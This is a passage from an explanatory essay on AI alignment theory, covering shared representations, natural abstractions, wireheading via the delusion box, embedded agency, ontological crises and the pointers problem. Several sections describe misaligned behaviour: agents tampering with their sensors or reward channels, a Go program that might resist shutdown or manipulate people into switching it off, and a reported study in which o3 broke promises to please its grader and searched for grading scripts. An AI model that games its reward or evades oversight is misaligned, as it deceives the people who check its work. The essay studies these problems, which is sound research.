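Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which the hypothesis has to be true. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a network that learns to give similar activations to two inputs that belong together, while a second part of its training keeps it from giving the same activations to everything. Suppose the world has finitely many states z, and each kind of data shows every state in its own way, so that g₁(z) might be a photograph of the state and g₂(z) a caption. If the networks for both kinds of data train on pairs that connect the same states, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation, then

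f₁(g₁(z)) = Q₁h(z) and f₂(g₂(z)) = Q₂h(z)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the trained networks, h is a description of the world that they share, and Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations. The proof works because photographs and captions are then two sets of labels for the same states, so both networks solve the same problem and reach the same solution up to a rotation.

Rotations are a very small subset of all possible reshufflings, although they may resemble Putnam's reshuffled words because they change every number and preserve all distances. If the activations are lists of k numbers, k matched examples are generally enough in the ideal case to identify the right rotation, which will then be correct for everything else.

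The choice of training pairs makes a large difference. Two photographs of one scene share only the scene, whereas two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and viewpoint, and a network may use part of its capacity to represent these. Training on good pairs therefore rewards a network for information that either view could supply, which is similar to the redundancy condition for a natural latent. Balestriero and LeCun treat next-word prediction as training on poor pairs, because the beginning and end of a document share an author's style as well as a subject. In their experiments, a text network trained on different captions of the same scenes needed 42 times fewer examples to match DINOv2 as closely as next-word prediction did on the same texts. With more data, a network of 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, while the best language model they tried,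 with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154.

Even 0.184 means that the two models share fewer than two neighbours in ten. The theorem assumes that every observation determines the complete state of the world, but a caption describes only part of what a photograph shows, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. They prove separately that the mismatch stays limited if the pairs differ only slightly, but a caption and a photograph may differ greatly.

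### Similar arrangements and different uses

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can sensibly ask whether they share values. For example, a young child may believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. The child and an adult could both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about whether a given split was fair. The paper's machine examples include an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background.

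Rane and colleagues warn that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. A neighbour score can't rule out the wolf mistake of relying on the snow instead of the animal, because a network could place photographs of wolves in snow close together either way. Part of their remedy is conversation. If you imagine a red apple when you hear the word and I imagine a green one, we can find out and adjust, and they want AI systems to be able to do the same.

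### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

How much this matters depends on how different an advanced system's concepts might become. Wentworth favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the physical world makes certain summaries useful to almost any mind. Wentworth's standard example is the gas in a sealed box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so before long no observer, however intelligent, can predict the gas better than someone who knows only its energy, volume and number of molecules. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would hardly be possible unless they had already picked out most of the things a word might refer to.

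Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts were "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, proposes that the two disagree mostly because Yudkowsky expects AI concepts to be this alien. If human concepts have no faithful translation within the system, nobody can give it a human goal or rely on it to follow an instruction, and tools for reading its activations will only ever be rough guides. In that case, Wentworth writes, a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

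Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than the 2022 statement. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised to find that an AI had thoughts about electrons, but expected less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in concepts that depend on how the thinker works, such as "easy to understand". Whether a problem is easy depends on who is trying to solve it, and an AI that experienced nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods worked on them. Yudkowsky put human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction) in this last group of concepts.

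Yudkowsky also suspected that more of their disagreement was about whether current training methods can aim a system at any chosen goal, even if a suitable translation exists. Wentworth, who also doesn't expect those methods to do this, doubted that they disagreed about it. So their main disagreement about translation is over concepts that depend on their users.

Lucius Bushnaq argued in the same discussion that an AI would need some of these concepts to predict people. Human values depend on what happens inside people, but so does behaviour, and treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. The natural latents theorem offers some support, since a trait such as generosity shows up in many of a person's separate decisions. Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq replied that people's accounts of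 their values also influence how they act, so a good predictor would keep track of both.

Good predictions may still not require human concepts. Wentworth described an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass a physics exam by computing which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points, without using the examiner's concepts at all. When a commenter asked what such a system would be missing, Wentworth replied that its goals would be in its own terms. If someone told it to improve a company in a way people would accept, its versions of "company" and "accept" might match ours in every case that came up during training and differ in new ones. (The difficulty of making a goal refer to something in a system's world model is the pointers problem.)

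Today's language models are much less alien than that. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they have to understand words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early on, which makes such concepts more likely to shape their motives. It acknowledges that a system can know what a word means without caring about it. Language models need human concepts to predict the human-written text they learn from, so their grasp of those concepts is weak evidence about a system that learned mostly from its own experiments. The tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis have a similar limitation, because people wrote the captions and took many of the photographs, choosing subjects that interested them.

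*The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes more informative experiments. Researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of physical systems, work out what each one represents, and look for what the representations have in common. Wentworth's view would gain support if networks that had never received human text shared variables that people also use, and if the match held in unfamiliar situations and improved as the networks became more capable. If more capable systems instead matched human concepts less and less closely on anything finer than broad categories, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

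Results about physical objects will do little to decide between the two views as they now stand, since Yudkowsky already expects human and machine concepts of such objects to overlap somewhat. A better test would look for concepts like "easy to understand" in a system that had learned very little from people, but existing experiments have mostly compared how models represent cars, animals and rooms.

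## Whether a program's goal is about its data or about the world

Even a system whose concepts matched ours could have a goal that concerned only its own readings. The refrigerator's second utility function, for example, scored the stored number and not the vials. If a program had more actions to choose from, what its goal scores would determine whether it had any reason to tamper with its readings.

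### What a goal can score

Poole and Mackworth's two functions cover the program's side of the loop, where s(t) is what the program has stored, p(t) is what its sensors deliver and c(t) is its command. Two more functions cover the other side. If w(t) is the state of the world,

w(t+1) = change(w(t), c(t))

p(t+1) = sense(w(t+1))

A utility function can score any of these four quantities.

| What the goal scores | In the refrigerator | Elsewhere |
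|---|---|---|
| Internal state, s | The register holds 550, the count for 5 °C | A program that scores its own confidence |
| Observation, p | The sensor delivers the signal for 5 °C | A game player that scores the points on its screen |
| Command, c | The command follows a given rule | A robot that scores only how often it twitches |
| State of the world, w | The vials are at 5 °C | A program that scores the number of paperclips in existence |

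Many goals combine several of these. A program that answers questions scores its output together with an internal state, because the right answer depends on the question it has stored. A person who wants to help others but refuses to lie to do so cares about both the world and their own actions.

Suppose the refrigerator stands in an unheated storeroom, where everything inside it settles at 1 °C on a winter night. The program now has a 100-watt heater for the cabinet and a 1-watt heater that keeps frost off the sensor, and it can write to its own memory. It compares its options for a 12-hour night, gaining a point for every hour it meets its goal and losing a point for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses.

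| Option | Goal: 550 in the register | Goal: sensor at 5 °C | Goal: vials at 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm the cabinet | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Warm only the sensor | 11.99 | 11.99 | −0.01 |
| Write 550 into the register | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If the cabinet heater is the only one available, a program with any of these goals switches it on, and an observer couldn't tell which goal it has. With all four options, the program that scores the vials still warms the cabinet. The one that scores the sensor warms only the sensor, and the one that scores the register writes 550 to it. In both these cases the vials stay at 1 °C all night, although the program has made no mistake by its own standard.

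The refrigerator's original program would do none of this, because it follows a rule and never compares options. A more elaborate program would also gain nothing by warming the sensor if it scored its own commands, giving itself a point whenever it obeyed the rule "cabinet heater on below 4 °C". But its score would depend only on obeying that rule, so if the sensor read four degrees too high, the program would get a perfect score while the vials were too cold.

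We can rule out few goals from a record of behaviour. A utility function that gives everything the same score makes any behaviour optimal, so we can never rule it out this way. If we assume that no two options ever tie, we can infer a little more. A program that scored only the commands, each with a fixed score, would always issue the same one, so a program that switches the heater on and off must be scoring something besides the command. We still can't tell whether its goal is about the register or the vials. To distinguish those goals, somebody has to create a situation in which they require different actions.

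### The channels of an ideal agent

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, has a goal about its data. At each step it sends out an action, a, and receives an observation, o, and a reward, r, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out its rule for choosing an action at step k, which looks ahead to a final step m. In slightly simplified notation, it is

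aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

Each sum runs over the observations and rewards that might come back, and each maximum picks the best action at that step. W, the weight of one possible sequence of observations and rewards, is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that would output this sequence when given AIXI's actions as input. Here ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. AIXI treats the shortest programs that fit its past data as the most likely descriptions of its environment.

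The formula assumes that actions leave through one fixed channel, observations and rewards arrive through another, and nothing else connects AIXI with its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. The player can study the game without thinking about their own brain, because their brain isn't in the game. AIXI doesn't even have a hypothesis in which its environment contains AIXI, because it considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer could carry out AIXI's own calculation.

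AIXI can learn which actions lead to high rewards, and its reward is just a number on the channel. If some action permanently sets that number to its maximum, AIXI will prefer that action to any amount of useful work.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this precise in 2011 with what they called the delusion box. The box sits between the environment and an ideal agent, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. If p is the real observation and d is the agent's program, the agent receives d(p). Ring and Orseau considered four agents of AIXI's general type, which differed in what they aimed for. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to deliver the maximum reward. An agent that tries to reach a goal it recognises by an observation sets the box to deliver that observation. An agent that maximises correct predictions sets the box to show it the same thing forever,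 because a constant observation is the easiest to predict.

The exception was an agent whose goal is to gain new knowledge. It has little use for the box, because it can already predict what a box of its own design will show it. But this goal doesn't protect the vials. A refrigerator with this goal would leave its sensor alone, but it might keep switching the compressor on and off to see what happened.

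These results describe agents that have unlimited computing power and know how the box works. They show that greater intelligence doesn't protect against taking such an option, but not how likely a real system is to discover one.

### Scoring a model of the world

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy that keeps the same ideal agent but changes what it scores. The agent first finds the model that best accounts for its history of actions and observations, h. That is the q with the highest value of

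P(h | q) × P(q)

where P(q) is how likely the model was beforehand and P(h | q) is how well it predicts the history. The agent then computes its utility from the states of this model, not from the observations.

In the winter storeroom, the history might show that the cabinet heater raises the reading slowly over hours, while the sensor heater raises it within a minute and the reading drops as soon as that heater goes off. The model that best explains both patterns has one variable for the sensor and another for the larger mass around it. If the utility function scores the larger mass, warming the sensor doesn't raise the score, and it does harm by depriving the program of the information it needs to keep the vials at the right temperature.

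The agent's model changes as its history grows, so it matters which version scores the futures it is considering. If the agent uses its present model, it will predict that the vials stay at 1 °C whatever the sensor later reads. If it uses its future model, it could gain by making that model inaccurate, for example by warming the sensor so gradually that the change looked like a warming cabinet. This would be a subtler form of the delusion box.

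Hibbard's remedy also can't give the agent information that its history lacks. The refrigerator with the drifted sensor could not distinguish a four-degree error from a warmer room, so a utility function based on its best model could also be wrong by four degrees. Someone has to specify which variable in a learned model represents the vials, and keep the goal linked to that variable when the model changes.

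### An agent inside its own environment

A real program runs on a computer that its actions can affect. The refrigerator's register is a circuit a few centimetres from the vials, and a heater could damage it or a technician could replace it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents embedded, and list four ways they differ from AIXI: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

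A program's output channel can be ambiguous. Suppose a clinic has two identical refrigerators running the same program on the same reading, so both produce the same output. If the program is deciding whether to risk overloading a fuse they share, it matters whether it treats its action as switching on one compressor or two. Demski and Garrabrant point out that which description is right depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

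Another difficulty arises when an agent knows its own rule. The usual way to evaluate an action A is to compute the probability of each outcome B given that action:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The refrigerator program always outputs 1 when the reading is 6.2. If it knew this, it would assign zero probability to outputting 0, so calculating what would happen if it did would mean dividing 0 by 0. AIXI avoids this problem by treating its actions as inputs that come from outside the environment and that it can vary freely.

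An embedded agent also has to work out how its data are connected with physical events. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their paper, call a claim about this connection a bridge hypothesis. A complete hypothesis then has two parts, one about the world and one about where the agent's data come from. For the refrigerator, the first part might be that the vials are at 5 °C. The bridge could take several forms:

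- The count is 500 plus ten times the temperature of the vials.
- The count is 500 plus ten times the temperature of whatever touches the sensor.
- The count is whatever value a certain memory circuit holds.

These explanations normally make the same predictions. But if somebody warms the sensor, the vials' temperature no longer explains the count, and if somebody overwrites the memory, the sensor's temperature doesn't explain it either.

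AIXI has no separate bridge hypothesis. A program q can simulate a whole world and then output the contents of one circuit in it, but AIXI uses only the output, so the bridge remains an implicit part of q. To have a goal about the vials, an agent must distinguish the vials in q from the evidence about them. The same knowledge is useful to an agent whose goal is about the register, because a program that represents its count as the contents of a memory circuit has the information it needs to write 550 there. A correct bridge hypothesis therefore makes a goal about the world possible but no more likely.

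Some researchers argue that boundaries exist in the world and are not just a convenience of theory. Andrew Critch defines a boundary as a part of a system that approximately separates the system's inside from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell, with some features that carry influence inwards and others that carry it outwards. The refrigerator's boundary is also approximate. Nearly all of the influence between its program and its vials passes through the sensor and the compressor, so a designer can treat these as the only channels until a technician opens the back panel.

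Michael Timothy Bennett has a more basic objection to the separation between program and world, which he calls computational dualism by analogy with Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body. He argues that software has no behaviour apart from the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about how intelligent a piece of software is by itself depends on an arbitrary choice of interpreter. AIXI's definition has this problem because the length of a program q depends on the computer it is written for. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen computer can ruin AIXI's behaviour. For example, AIXI will never depart from a fixed routine if the choice of computer gives enough weight to programs in which any departure brings zero reward forever.

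The refrigerator is an ordinary example of Bennett's point. If an electrician reverses the output circuit so that a stored 1 switches the compressor off, the same code lets the vials get warmer when they are already too warm. The code alone therefore doesn't determine whether the program protects vaccines or ruins them. Once the wiring is known, the question has a definite answer, which Bennett's argument doesn't undermine. His objection is strongest when someone predicts a program's goals without considering the machine, the sensors and the surroundings.

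### Whether a Go program cares about atoms

Researchers had much the same dispute in 2022, after Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. A familiar argument is that almost any goal gives a powerful agent a reason to gather resources, including the atoms that people are made of. One participant replied that this depends on what the goal is about, and that a program like AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could become vastly better without having a reason to gather atoms, because atoms don't appear in its utility function.

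This defender of the Go program also argued that if you play a far stronger chess program while secretly aiming only to have more pawns after ten moves, you may well succeed, even though the program has a use for pawns too. The defender shared Bennett's view of interfaces, remarking that AlphaGo would no longer be formidable if connected to a chessboard. They conceded that a program learns from the game as a particular computer runs it, rather than from the abstract game, but expected any resulting oddity to look more like a short circuit than an interest in the universe.

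A critic replied that "doesn't care about atoms" could describe three quite different programs.

| What the program can think about | The critic's verdict |
|---|---|
| Only a Go board, with no notion of a larger world | Much safer, but less useful, and people won't restrict themselves to it |
| Physics as well, but it doesn't know that a larger world contains its game | Safe only as long as people can deceive something that may be much cleverer than they are |
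| Physics and the larger world, though it still scores only the game | Unsafe, because controlling the world is a way to control the game |

To support the last verdict, the critic argued that a program could kill everyone to make sure nobody ever shut down its game. The defender replied that whether a simulation keeps running is a fact about our world, not an event in the game. Nothing in the rules of Go corresponds to someone pulling the plug, and assuming that a program minds being unplugged treats it as a person.

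Whether the rejoinder works depends on how the utility function scores an unfinished game. Suppose the program wins 90% of the games it finishes, and people switch it off during 10% of its games, whatever the position. If an unfinished game scores zero, the program's average is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and preventing people from switching it off would raise that to 0.9. If the program scores only the share of finished games that it wins, the average is 0.9 either way, and the defender is right that it would gain nothing by preventing them. But this second rule would reward the program for getting people to switch it off when it was losing. If it did this in all ten of the games it was losing out of 100, its record would be 90 wins out of 90.

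The critic also gave examples that don't involve the plug. More hardware would let the program search further and win more often, and direct access to its memory would let it edit the board. These events are outside the game, but they still matter because they affect what happens in it. The critic compared this to somebody who cared only about next year but would still try to influence this year.

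The defender can escape these examples only by making the goal completely abstract. Whether a move wins from a given position is a mathematical fact that hardware can't change. But a program that scores the quality of the moves it actually outputs still benefits from hardware, because the output is a physical event. Another participant took the abstract version further by imagining an AI and a small artificial world as one mathematical structure, which people only simulate and watch, and from which they could copy useful designs. Manipulating the spectators would change the simulation but not the structure, so an AI whose goal lay entirely within the structure would reject that plan as a waste of effort. Someone objected that this seemed fatalistic for an agent with preferences, and that designs from an artificial world would ignore many constraints that people take for granted.

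A Go program that knows about the outside world is dangerous only if its score also depends on some physical record of the game and it chooses among physical actions by their effect on that score. Training doesn't clearly determine whether the program learns to pursue a physical score or an abstract one, because the abstract game and the computer's record of it agree in every training game.

Training may also produce no such score at all. Another participant pointed out that a program trained to play Go may just have habits that won games during training. They proposed an experiment with a button that lets the program cheat. In one mode, the program predicts the result of a move and learns that pressing the button always wins. In the other, it chooses moves, but pressing the button doesn't affect its training score. The participant was unsure whether the program would press the button when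 choosing moves, but thought developers could probably prevent it by never letting the training feedback depend on the button. The program could then know how to cheat without tending to do it. Agents that learn by carrying out tasks on a computer don't have that protection, because actions outside the intended solution can affect their score.

### Language models that side with the grader

When a language model learns to program by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its code, perhaps by running tests on it. The grader stands in for working code as the refrigerator's sensor stands in for the vials, and training could produce a model that aims at working code or one that aims at the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to find out which. They call a model reward-seeking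 to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

As with the cabinet heater, watching the model in normal operation doesn't show which goal it has when the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted. Simply stating this in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that the user would have preferred.

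Instead, they trained models further on invented documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 memos, articles and other texts that took it for granted. One set might describe OpenAI's graders as favouring list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and another might describe users as favouring ordinary loops. A second copy of the model received documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described AI models acting on these preferences, since a model might then have imitated them. If f is the feature, the measure is

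gap = R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of the model's programs that contain f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Early experiments failed because they changed the belief about only one party at a time, which left the results ambiguous. Researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required list comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and began using list comprehensions. The improved method removes this ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

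Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, rose during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership.

Another test concerned honesty. The model made an explicit promise and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy read that the grader rewards completing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy read the reverse.

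| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. But the late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The 9% figure is more informative, because it suggests that when this version kept its word, it did so largely because of what it believed the grader would reward.

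Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On average, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and a version trained to exploit faulty tests shifted 86.

A reward-seeking model is closer to the program that warms the sensor than to the one that writes 550 into its own register. A grader's verdict is an event in the world, and the model aims at the instrument people use to check its work. Using double quotes to please a grader is harmless, but both early and late versions of o3 also looked for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic changed activations inside Claude Fable 5 to work against its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

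The method assumes that a model's concept of "the grader" matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues argue that this is likely, because any capable model in training would benefit from representing the process that scores it. Wentworth similarly expects different minds to share useful abstractions. Højmark's team included a fictional EU law as a comparison because it has no natural connection to the model's situation. The results cover only the kinds of tasks they tested, and a model that attends to graders when it programs may not do so in conversation.

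### Why varied training might favour the grader

A model could learn a separate trick for each type of task, or it could learn to work out what the grader wants and do that. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training favours the general strategy. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems. If there are ten types of problem, it practises each trick on 100 problems, but if there are 1,000 types, it practises each trick on only one. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward on all 1,000 problems in either case. In the mathematical model, this strategy can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

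Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops trait selection decomposition, a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This paper, too, predicts that with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Doing what the developers intend also works across many environments, so variety alone doesn't explain why a model would follow the grader instead. The difference has to come from problems on which the grader is wrong. If the grader rewards something unintended in 50 of the 1,000 problems, a model that follows it can earn reward on all 1,000, while one that follows the developers can earn reward on only 950. More accurate graders would reduce this advantage. But even a perfect grader would create no pressure to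 follow the developers rather than the grader, because both strategies would earn the same reward.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to OpenAI's training. Researchers could test the variety explanation by training copies of an open model on ten, a hundred and a thousand types of problem, with the same amount of computing for each, and measuring the gap in each copy.

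## Keeping a goal attached to the same thing when the world model changes

A program with a goal about the vials has to find them in its world model, and that model may change as the program learns. Suppose the refrigerator's programmers define temperature by the motion of atoms. Later the program adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its goal is still defined in terms of atoms, so the program can't score any state of the new model until something translates the goal into the new model's terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses a similar example and calls this situation an ontological crisis.

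### Why the standard example is about diamonds

The usual test case is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any atom with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The agent's score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

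Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a crisp definition. If an agent told to make people happy did something terrible, its programmers might have defined happiness badly, but that explanation is much less likely with diamond. The thought experiment also gives the agent unlimited computing power. In the easiest version, nothing can damage its computer and it meets no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to write the program even under these conditions.

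Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website Yudkowsky founded, splits the remaining difficulty into two parts. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since something undiscovered could underlie protons and quarks. Or they may know exactly what diamond is, but not where to find it in the agent's model. AIXI is an extreme case of the second difficulty, because any program that predicts its data can serve as a hypothesis. One such program might predict the next webcam picture by simulating a universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the picture will be. The amount of diamond around AIXI might then be represented only in the thoughts of a simulated scientist.

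In practice, the second difficulty would probably arise before the first, because a system may find a more efficient way to store its knowledge of carbon long before it discovers any new physics. A probe fitted to its old activations could then give meaningless results.

### An agent with no concept of a nucleus

Arbital's main example is a version of AIXI whose programmers knew about atoms but not nuclei. Every hypothesis it can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms in a fixed format, where carbon is type 6 and each atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent measures the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

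Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The agent can't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the results is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. Under this hypothesis, all the diamonds we know are simulated, and only diamonds outside the simulation count. The agent would try to make more of those, and it is hard to guess what it would do.

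Adding hypotheses with nuclei doesn't help if the rule for counting diamonds stays the same. The agent chooses the action a with the highest

expected score = Σ P(h) × U(h, a)

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and U(h, a) is the score if h is true. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that nuclei exist. In those universes it finds no type-6 atoms, so the score is 0 whatever it does, and the other 0.1% determines every choice. Turning Mars into diamond would score nothing, while a plan with a tiny chance of producing one diamond outside the supposed simulation would score more than nothing.

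Even a sensible translation leaves some decisions open. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, and programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have specified whether the goal covers both. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how much to care about a creature with only some of them, even if we know everything about its brain.

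The agent could ask its programmers what its goal refers to, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If the old model described them as arrangements of indivisible carbon atoms and the new one contains no such atoms, the agent can't identify them either.

One commenter on the article considered the problem an artefact of the example, in which it is tempting to write "diamond" directly into the agent's physics. They argued that an agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same process to relearn it under new physics, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust by themselves. This is a good reply to the type-6 example, but it depends on the learning process learning "diamond" and not "whatever makes this picture appear". The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

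### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tried to automate the translation. Both the old and the new model have a finite number of hidden states, and they share the same actions and possible sensor readings. In each model, a table Tˣ for each action x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a single table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

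The method looks for a map φ that converts each new state into probabilities over the old states. If U scores the old states, a new state s then gets the score

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

summed over the old states t. A second map, ψ, converts old states into new ones. A good pair of maps makes

ψ Tˣ(old) φ ≈ Tˣ(new) and A(old) φ ≈ A(new)

The first condition is that translating a new state into old terms, predicting the action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same answer as using the new model directly. The same conditions must hold with the two models swapped. A computer then adjusts φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

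In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best map from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying that map to another goal, which de Blanc did not consider.

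| New cell | Old cell | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The map is less accurate in the middle. A step right from the new cell 3 always leads to cell 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36% and cell 5 a 50% probability. This doesn't affect the original goal, because the sensors identify the ends.

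Whether the agent ends up in the correct place depends on why its programmers chose the original goal. In the old corridor, the right end was also the fourth cell from the left. If they chose that cell because it has a power socket, the agent should now stop one step before the end. Neither model contains information about whether they meant the fourth cell or the right end.

The method also cannot distinguish between two states that respond identically to every action and give identical readings, such as a real diamond and a fake that would pass every test the agent could perform.

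De Blanc called the method a beginning that was ad hoc, too slow for large models and defined only for finite ones. A critic pointed out another difficulty, using the example of an agent whose goal is to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions. If the line turns out to have a hundred positions, and new positions 90 to 99 all translate as old position 9, the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. A map that uses probabilities could smooth out these steps in value, but the critic argued that the agent would also need preferences about how to extend its goals.

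The same critic doubted that an agent would usually have to construct a map, because the evidence for a new theory tends to suggest one. Relativity, for instance, came with a rule for combining velocities. Nuclear physics had to explain chemistry, so physicists identified the chemists' carbon with the nucleus that has six protons. This should make the diamond maximizer's translation easier, if its design lets it consider the new theory.

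### When the goal comes from people

The diamond maximizer's programmers at least have a definition to translate, but most of what people want has never been defined. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables in people's own world models. For example, someone whose brother disappeared ten years ago wants him to be alive and happy, not just to believe that he is. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, such variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and to define "correspond".

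Sometimes a variable you value corresponds to nothing in the world, as with the happiness of ghosts. In other cases, you never compute the variable. You can value the happiness of strangers you will never think about, because to make a choice, you only need to compare the things it affects. If your utility is a sum with one term for each person alive, and your choice affects only your neighbour, you can ignore the other terms. The data also may not determine the variable, since a smile can hide pain, and no video of a tree shows where all its atoms are.

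An AI that tries to help a person will therefore repeat the mistakes in that person's world model if it uses that model, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

Asking people doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose the AI shows them pictures from possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. They will rank a world low if the pictures include news of a massacre, but they will miss a massacre that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. If it asks them to rank its possible actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and they may lack the concepts to understand some of them, just as medieval farmers had no concept of genetic engineering.

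Wentworth expects some variables to correspond across world models. Examining one tree reveals something about other trees, so even a very different mind would probably notice the pattern. Natural latents are an attempt to state when variables will correspond, although *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says the theory has too few worked examples.

Abram Demski, who has also written about pointers to human values, separated several problems that people discuss under this name. One is that nobody can evaluate everything they care about, so it is unclear what a more accurate evaluation of their values would be. Another is that many combinations of values and beliefs would produce the same behaviour. Instead of a full list of people's wants, a system could have the goal of helping people get what they want, but it might then change what they want to something easier to provide.

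Demski uses depression as an example of mismatched ontologies. People usually think of it as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that used the psychologists' model might treat patients better, but it would have no variable for "depression" to reduce. Demski suggests that the AI's estimates should track the truth, according to the person's own beliefs about what counts as tracking it. For example, you might trust a very good psychiatrist more than yourself to judge how depressed somebody is, even if the psychiatrist thinks about depression quite differently. The AI shouldn't aim just to match the person's own estimate, because it could do that by deceiving them.

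### Learning that there are no ghosts

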